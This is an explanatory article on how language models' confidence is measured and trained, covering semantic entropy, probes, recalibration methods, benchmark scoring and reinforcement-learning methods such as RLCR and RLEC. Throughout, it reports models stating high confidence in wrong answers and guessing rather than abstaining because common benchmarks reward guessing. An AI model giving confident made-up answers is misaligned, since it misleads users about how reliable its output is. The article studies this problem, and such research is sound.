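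Because a model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, asking the same question again can produce a different answer. If seven of ten replies name Sugeno, the agreement is 70%. Measuring agreement requires no access to the model's internals, but generating ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. For free text, someone also has to decide which replies count as the same answer.

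Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sampled several answers to each question and used a language model to check whether each answer implied the other. If the implication held both ways, they put the two answers in the same group. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

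H = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

Suppose a model gives ten replies to the award question: three are "Michio Sugeno", two are "Professor Sugeno", one is "It was Sugeno", three are "Hiroshi Inose" and one is "John Hopfield". These replies have five different wordings, with an entropy of 1.50. Grouping them by meaning leaves three answers, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and lowers the entropy to 0.90. The difference of 0.60 comes only from the different ways of naming Sugeno. If all ten replies had the same meaning, the entropy over meanings would be zero.

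Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just as ten identical correct answers do.

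Consistent errors may be common. When Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, Gemma was right all ten times on 48.2% of the questions and wrong all ten times on 36.5%. The results do not include how often the wrong answers matched one another, but wherever they did, a confidence score based on agreement would have been as high for them as for the right answers. The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.999 for repeated sampling, which appears to come from counting how many of the ten answers were correct. That count requires an answer key, which a system in use does not have, so it can only count how many answers agree.

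#### Probes

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. To train one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each list "right" or "wrong" to match the model's answer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and converts the total to a probability.

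Cacioli trained six probes on Gemma, at three layers and two positions in the text. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837. The best probe used a middle layer and the last token of the answer. The probe that the study had named as its main one used the last layer and scored 0.805, which is the fairer figure to quote because picking the best of six after seeing the results favours probes that scored well by chance. Both scores are far above the 0.554 for stated percentages, but the probes learned from 2,000 marked trivia questions, while the percentages came from a bare prompt.

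A trained probe adds very little computation to answering a question. However, it requires access to the model's activations, which outside users of closed models don't have, and training it requires questions with marked answers. It may also learn the features of hard questions in its training set instead of general signs of error, and then fail on new topics.

Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer, so the system needs repeated samples only during training. Such a probe doesn't need an answer key but, like semantic entropy itself, it misses errors that the model makes every time.

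### Correcting the figures afterwards

None of these methods guarantees calibrated figures, and semantic entropy isn't on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can correct the figures without retraining the model. They run the model on *held-out* questions, which they kept out of both training and the final test, and record each confidence figure and whether the answer was right. They then fit a rule that converts the raw figures into corrected ones, and apply it unchanged to new questions.

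*Temperature scaling* has only one number to fit. Before a model assigns probabilities to the options, it computes a raw score for each, called a *logit*. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive constant T before converting it to a probability:

P(option i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Setting T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence in the leading option, while setting it below 1 raises that confidence. To choose T, researchers try different values on the held-out questions and keep the one with the lowest *log loss*, the average of −ln P(correct option), which falls as the correct options get higher probabilities.

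A hypothetical model gives the four answer options logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 on each of 100 held-out questions. Its first choice is right 58 times, its second 21, its third 13 and its fourth 8.

| T | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 11% | 4% | 2% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 58% | 21% | 13% | 8% | 1.11 |
| 4 | 41% | 25% | 19% | 15% | 1.18 |

At T = 1, the model is 83% confident in a choice that is right 58% of the time. At T = 2, its probabilities match the results, and the log loss is lowest. At T = 4, the model is underconfident. Real logits differ from question to question, so no single T will fit them all this well.

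Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer a model chooses from a list of options, because dividing two numbers by the same positive constant keeps the larger one larger. In the table, the first choice is 7.4 times as probable as the second before scaling and 2.7 times as probable at T = 2. The ratio never falls below 1, however large T becomes. But if software applied the temperature at every token of a longer answer, a different complete answer could become the most probable.

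Temperature scaling can also change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose a model splits 60% to 40% between two of four options on one question, and on another gives 64% to the leading option and 12% to each of the other three. The second answer starts out more confident, but at T = 2 its probability falls to 43%, while the first answer's falls to 55%. AUROC can therefore shift a little, but accuracy can't.

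Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce one image classifier's expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, and found that this simple method often did better than more elaborate ones.

*Logistic scaling*, or *Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, has two numbers to fit. It takes any score s, such as a stated percentage or a semantic entropy, and converts it to

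corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))).

The second number helps in the earlier example of 100 answers, where the system was right 75% of the time when it stated 90% and 60% of the time when it stated 60%. If s is the logarithm of the stated odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then a = 0.39 and b = 0.25 correct the 90% to 75% and leave the 60% unchanged. The same rule turns a stated 80%, which never occurred in the data, into 69%. A temperature of 2 would also correct the 90% to 75%, but it would lower the accurate 60% to 55%.

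Logistic scaling assumes that the right correction follows a smooth S-shaped curve. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that higher raw confidence should never lead to lower corrected confidence. Take 100 held-out answers, with 20 at each of five stated levels:

| Stated confidence | Right out of 20 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 40% |
| 60% | 11 | 52.5% |
| 70% | 10 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 14 | 70% |
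| 90% | 15 | 75% |

The answers at 70% were right less often than those at 60%, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both the combined accuracy of 21 out of 40. The other groups are already in order and keep their own accuracy.

This flexibility requires more data. A difference of one right answer in 20 could easily be chance, and an isotonic rule fitted to a few dozen answers will copy such accidents. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that isotonic regression did as well as logistic scaling or better once it had about 1,000 examples, but tended to overfit with fewer. For a hospital with 200 marked answers, logistic scaling is the safer choice.

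### What post-training did to calibration

Pretraining encourages calibration because developers also minimise the log loss there, with the next token in place of the correct option. If a word follows a certain phrase 60% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 80% will have a higher loss on average than one that gives it 60%. In post-training, however, a model can often get more reward by putting nearly all its probability on the most likely answer.

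OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that post-training made the model less well calibrated. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar change in a model trained on human preferences, and setting the temperature to 2.5 corrected most of it. This worked because the training had mainly sharpened the probabilities overall, which a single constant can reverse.

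More recent work has found the same effect in free-text answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran and colleagues sampled repeated answers and grouped them by meaning. For base models, agreement among the answers matched accuracy well, although nobody had trained the models for this. The match was lost after reinforcement learning for instruction-following, and also when the model reasoned step by step before answering. They explain that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing, which it can't do on a problem it has to work out first.

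In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon and colleagues found that in 33 of 36 settings, reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of similar models that answer directly. But in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence, even for wrong answers, and that longer reasoning made them more overconfident.

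Post-training can therefore make one source of confidence less reliable while another improves, and the activations may still contain information about likely errors even when the stated percentages are nearly useless. Cacioli cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that a model encodes calibration and the confidence it will state in unrelated directions of its internal state. That would explain how Gemma's probes could do well while its percentages did badly.

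Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's comparison on the leading closed models of 2026, because they don't have the base models and can only test the finished product.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists results for more than 50 models. Each model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, and another model marks the answer against a key.

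The calibration error on this list is a root-mean-square error, not the ECE. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. For the 100 answers, where a group of 60 has a gap of 15 points and a group of 40 has none, it is √(0.60 × 0.15²) = 0.116, or about 12%, while the ECE is 9%.

When the exam first came out, the models tested were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%. By late 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' list answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39%. The model with the lowest calibration error, 20%, answered 46.5% correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a new entry, answered 46.1% correctly but had no published calibration error.

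Much of the drop in calibration error from above 80% to 39% could have come from higher accuracy alone. A model that always states 94% confidence will have an error of 86% if it is right 8% of the time, and 39% if it is right 55% of the time. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its root-mean-square error, so the published figures put an upper limit on how confident each model was. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's figures for several models as of May 2026, and the last column here adds each model's accuracy and error.

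| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80% | 84% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has a much lower calibration error than Amazon's Nova Pro, but the limits on their average confidence are almost equal. Their calibration errors differ by 33 points and their accuracies by 32, so Opus 4.7 may have expressed just as much confidence and been right more often. By contrast, the model with a calibration error of 20% had an average confidence of at most about 67%, so it must have expressed real doubt on many questions.

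The way the exam's questions were selected also exaggerates overconfidence. Scale Labs reports that a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, done no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions selected this way. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, 20 will be wrong, and on an exam made up of those 20 questions it would have 80% confidence and zero accuracy. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which weren't used to select the questions.

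Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve, because where the key is wrong, a confident right answer is scored as a confident error. Scale Labs expects leading models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original exam and has introduced a version with ongoing corrections.

These problems make the error a poor estimate of how overconfident a model is on ordinary questions, though it can still help to compare models of similar accuracy. The Center for AI Safety also uses it to assess risk. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center averages miscalibration on the exam with results from five other tests, including one of resistance to misuse, into an index of how risky a model is. A model can lower its calibration error just by knowing more, so part of any improvement in that component may not reflect greater caution.

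### Right, wrong and unanswered on AA-Omniscience

A second benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models can answer or decline without stating their confidence, and they are scored on how often they answer correctly, answer incorrectly and decline.

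Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so it is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

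The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, but it is easy to misread as a share of all answers. The news item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it that way, yet reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which can't both be shares of the same total. The model was wrong on 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly the net score of 13 that the item reports.

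A different model leads on each measure in v1.1. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis does not list abstention rates among its headline figures, but readers can estimate them for two of these models by treating the net score as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

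| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Selective risk (wrong answers among full answers) | 24% | 7% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

(Carbon's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) A hallucination rate of 69% means that when Fable 5.1 fails to get a question right, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The share of its full answers on this test that are wrong is lower, about 24%.

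The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Under a threshold of 90%, where a wrong answer loses nine points, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about half a point. A user who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1, while one who can't should prefer Carbon.

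A low hallucination rate by itself may only mean that a model declines most questions. In August 2026, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that ranked far below the top models for accuracy. Argon had a rate of 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so its score can't be above 46. With so few errors, it must have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and left about half or more without a full answer.

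Artificial Analysis tests models on both public questions, which they could have memorised, and private ones. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

Net scores on the original version rose quickly within a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 13, and by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 43, with an accuracy of 65%. Between those two models, right answers rose by 11 percentage points and wrong answers fell by about 19, so the drop in wrong answers contributed more to the gain. The October scores aren't comparable with these because v1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

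## Why do models answer when they are unsure, and can training change that?

On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 answered wrongly about twice as often as it declined or gave a partial answer, even though wrong answers lose points. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing to pretraining, which produces a model that makes up plausible answers when it lacks knowledge, and to benchmarks, most of which give a better score for guessing than for admitting ignorance.

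"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example about the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the date three times and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Errors left by pretraining

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If a base model never saw the date in its training text, the best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but if the model writes a date, the reader sees a flat statement that will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The model could write "I don't know" instead, but it will do so only about as often as people do in its training text, and people who write about birthdays usually know them.

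Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this by using the model as a judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers, and otherwise rejects it. They imagine testing the judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and show that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ.

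V is the number of valid responses. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the judge's cut-off as the gap between how often the model's own statements pass and how often statements from the training text pass. For birthdays missing from the training text, the judge does no better than chance and is wrong half the time. Twice one half is 1, so when the model answers such a question, it will almost always be wrong.

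Pretraining minimises log loss, which encourages calibration and so keeps the calibration error, δ, small. A base model that never made a mistake would have to be miscalibrated. For example, a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of the text it learned from.

To estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of past observations that occurred only once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that birthday, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday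 questions wrong. These errors are on birthdays the model never saw, and the birthdays it saw once are used only to estimate how many it never saw.

The 20% figure is an approximation for very large collections of text, because the full theorem also subtracts a term that shrinks as the data grow. Before subtracting any miscalibration, the minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million birthday statements and about 8% with one million. The theorem also assumes that the questions resemble the training text and that the text contains no mistakes. Mistakes in real text should raise the error rate.

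Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found one. Reasoning helps with a problem like this because the question contains everything needed to solve it, but it can't recover a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data.

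### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned. But ordinary grading favors guessing over giving no answer, so if two models have learned the same facts and only one indicates when it is unsure, the one that guesses will rank higher.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and the main accuracy score of Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to mark replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6 points, but one that doesn't help the user gets only 3 or 4, so "I don't know" may score lower than an invented answer. The ten benchmarks came from prominent leaderboards in 2025 and are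 not a random sample of all tests. AA-Omniscience, released later that year, penalises wrong answers.

In OpenAI's article about the research, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | 54% | 76% |

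The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but the newer model scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 4%. More than half of the newer model's answers were still wrong, so with a penalty of one point per error, it would have scored higher by never answering.

The comparison shows how much the scoring matters, but not that scoring caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. An earlier experiment by Terven and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. One got a point for each right answer and nothing otherwise, while the other also lost points for errors. They then scored both with penalties for errors, at thresholds of 60% and 80%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the version trained with penalties averaged +0.03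 points per question and the other −0.13. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. Rewards that treat errors and abstentions the same therefore produce more harmful guessing, although the experiment doesn't show how strongly public leaderboards influence the rewards that developers choose.

### Objections to the explanation

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, are inevitable only in base models, whereas several writers have argued that they are inevitable in language models generally. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them by answering the questions it covers and saying "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that hallucinations are not strictly inevitable, but such a program would be far less useful than a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises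 beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A useful model may therefore have to make some errors, though it need not guess as often as o4-mini did.

Web search reduces errors by supplying missing facts, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) count it among the effective remedies in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. But search does not fully solve the problem, because a test that scores only accuracy still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing clear.

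Kalai and colleagues propose adding confidence targets to the established tests, so that abstaining when unsure improves the scores that developers already report. They think that adding new hallucination tests while leaving the existing ones unchanged would achieve little, because a model that abstains more would do better on the few new tests but worse on the many old ones.

Better scoring discourages low-confidence answers, but a model that is 97% confident in a popular misconception should still state it under a 90% confidence target. Correcting that error requires better knowledge or better calibration.

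### Announcing the payoffs in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model how its answers will be scored, without retraining it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence figure, and told them they would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also gave the models five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If a model abstained, they then asked for its best guess anyway, to find out whether the answer it had withheld was right.

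With these payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident, so fewer than 30% of its answers should be wrong. The researchers tested three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

| Model | Answered, plain question | Wrong among those | Answered, I-CALM | Wrong among those | Wrong when the same number are chosen by stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
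| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53% | 56% | 36% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 44% | 71% | 32% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 68% | 45% | 52% | 57% |

All three models became more careful, but none kept its errors below 30%. The last column shows a simple alternative: rank a model's answers by stated confidence and release the same number, starting with the most confident. I-CALM clearly beat this alternative only on Llama. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over it in how well the abstentions picked out errors, but that average combines a 78% gain on Llama, a 16% gain on Gemini and an 8% loss on GPT-5 mini.

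The prompt still avoided the excess caution that simpler instructions caused. When the researchers just told Llama to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions. Asking for a confidence figure seems to prevent some of this caution, since GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with that request and 25% without it.

The models did not adjust to the scoring rules in the way that would maximize their expected score. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have raised the confidence it required before answering from 70% to more than 99%. Instead, the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40, the model should have stopped answering, since even a right answer earned only 1 point. The share of its answers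 that were wrong fell to 28.5%, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. Announced rewards and penalties can therefore make a model more or less cautious, but they don't determine how confident it must be to answer.

### Fixed penalties and rewards for honest confidence

Developers can instead build the payoffs into training. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for such questions, the model produces several responses to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

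*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthRL, a method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. A model that maximises this reward answers when it is more than 50% confident. A fixed penalty trains only one confidence threshold into the model, so a hospital and a quiz app would need different versions. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty.

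A different approach is to reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately and let each user choose a threshold. Damani and colleagues proposed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) under the name RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and its reward is

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected size of that term is

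p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The model's choice of c affects only the last part, which is smallest when c equals p. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 points for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The model therefore does best by reporting the answer's true chance of being right. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*.

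Under many natural scoring rules, honest reporting does not minimize a model's average penalty. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the model's reported confidence and the outcome, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

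The point for a right answer also has to be large enough relative to the confidence penalty. Under RLCR, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right scores p² on average, so it gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also strictly proper, an honest report of 50% confidence would score about −0.19 on average. The model could score zero, which is higher, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

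The RLCR reward equals twice a model's average score across all confidence thresholds t from 0 to 1, as He and colleagues prove. At each threshold, the model answers whenever its confidence c is at least t, and it earns 1 − t for a right answer and loses t for a wrong one. Training with RLCR therefore rewards decisions that would be good at every threshold.

#### Why stated confidence stays high

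Training a model under a rule that rewards honesty most doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to be honest. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined the confidence that three models stated before any such training. Nearly all the figures clustered at a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and fewer than 5% were below 50%.

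Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces. Suppose a model is right on 30% of a certain kind of question but reports 90% confidence in 99 of every 100 responses and 30% in the other. Reporting 30% earns 0.36 points more on average, but the model does it so rarely that training pushes it towards that figure only about a twenty-fifth as hard as if it reported the two figures equally often. Wang and colleagues prove that the push on any confidence value is limited by how often the model states that value.

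In experiments with Qwen3-8B, RLCR cut the expected calibration error on mathematics tests from 34% to 14% and raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. But the trained model's confidence changed too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each training question and assign each response a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is correct and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct responses get 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 is still 60%. They then train on equal numbers of responses at each confidence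 level. The model learns the confidence values from all the responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn mistakes.

With this preparation, RLCR reached a calibration error of 9% and an AUROC of 0.86 on the mathematics tests. On other subjects, the calibration error remained at 18%.

### Training a model to follow a confidence target

A model can follow a confidence target, such as "answer only if you are more than 90% confident", by either answering or abstaining, without having to report its confidence as a number. Testers can check this by changing the target and seeing whether the model's accuracy and abstention change to match. Kalai and colleagues call this match *behavioural calibration*.

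An earlier attempt to train this, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), failed. Its developers put a randomly chosen target t in each prompt and set the penalty for errors at t/(1 − t), but the model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. They blamed the noise from training on many targets at once. The Reinforced Hesitation paper argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk.

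He and colleagues found a simpler cause in the training algorithm. ERT used a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which converts each reward into an *advantage*, the strength of the push towards or away from a response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. For example, a group might have eight responses to one question, six of them wrong and two saying "I don't know".

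| Target | Reward for a wrong answer | Advantage: wrong | Advantage: "I don't know" | Without the division: wrong | Without the division: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 90% | −9 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −2.25 | +6.75 |

The penalty is nine times larger at the higher target, but so is the standard deviation, and dividing by it gives the model the same push to abstain at both targets. The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. If all the responses get the same reward, there is no push. The size of the penalty affects the result only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

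Their method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), subtracts the group average but leaves out the division. Without the division, a few groups with high targets can overwhelm training, because the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 99 points at a target of 99%. He and colleagues therefore multiply every reward at target t by (1 − t)ᵇ. The multiplier is the same for right answers, errors and abstentions, so answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. At a target of 90%, the rewards for a right and a wrong answer are 1 and −9 when b is 0, and 0.1 and −0.9 when b is 1.

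They increase b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, the model hardly distinguished them. Putting the division back also made the results for different targets nearly identical, which supports their explanation of why ERT failed.

He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 30,000 questions, half mathematical and half factual, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among the answers given rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with ERT, TruthRL or ordinary right-or-wrong rewards barely changed. On hard competition mathematics, RLEC also responded to changes of one percentage point in the target, and at low targets it removed many wrong answers while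 keeping nearly all the right ones.

But 81% is still below the 90% target. The shortfall is more than nine points, because a calibrated model that answered only when it was more than 90% confident would be right more than 90% of the time on average. Averaging over all targets hides this problem, because the model could meet targets of up to 50% without abstaining. It was right on 57% of the test questions when it had to answer every one.

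The results were much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, where the model was right on only 5% of the questions when it had to answer. Its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points across the ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The average shortfall was 39 points for the model trained with ordinary rewards, and would be 45 for a model that got every answer wrong. The RLEC model abstained more, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. He et al. attribute errors on such questions mostly to missing knowledge. These questions ask for the kind of arbitrary facts covered by Kalai et al.'s theorem, for which a model most needs to recognise that it doesn't know the answer.

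On a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC and RLCR had about the same selective risk when they answered the same share of questions. RLEC's main advantage was that it followed the stated targets more closely and could reach lower coverage, while RLCR's confidence figures came only in steps of ten percentage points. Training with confidence targets therefore seems to improve how a model applies a threshold more than how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

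### Using a separate answer-checker

Terven and colleagues left the model itself unchanged and trained a separate component to judge its answers and decide which ones to release. They had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and marked all 8,000. They then trained the component, an *adapter* (a small set of additional weights), to predict whether each answer was right from the question and the answer alone. They calibrated its scores on another 500 questions.

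They also trained the model itself with four versions of reinforcement learning. They compared all the methods on TriviaQA and on NQ-Open, a set of Google search questions, using their score of 1 − t for a right answer and −t for an error, with the threshold t set to 65% and 85%. The table averages results over both thresholds and includes the reinforcement learning version with the highest score.

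| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among those | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among those | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Model's own P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
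| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the checker released 50% more answers than the model's own calibrated P(True), and a much smaller share of them were wrong. At the 85% threshold, P(True) released two of the 2,000 answers, while the checker released 20.9%, and 11.3% of those were wrong.

The gain came from new information about individual answers. When the researchers used the same 8,000 marked answers only to rescale P(True), the results hardly changed. The checker ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often, raising AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85.

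The checker also scored higher than all four versions trained by reinforcement learning, but Terven and colleagues did not plan a direct test between them. The reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions, compared with the checker's 2,000, and their results varied widely between runs. The reward may also have been a poor choice. Terven and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, but throughout training they kept the reward that corresponds to b = 1 in RLEC. He and colleagues found that reward too weak to teach a model to distinguish targets. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a version whose reward ignored the threshold. The two studies used different models and amounts of data, so this explanation remains untested.

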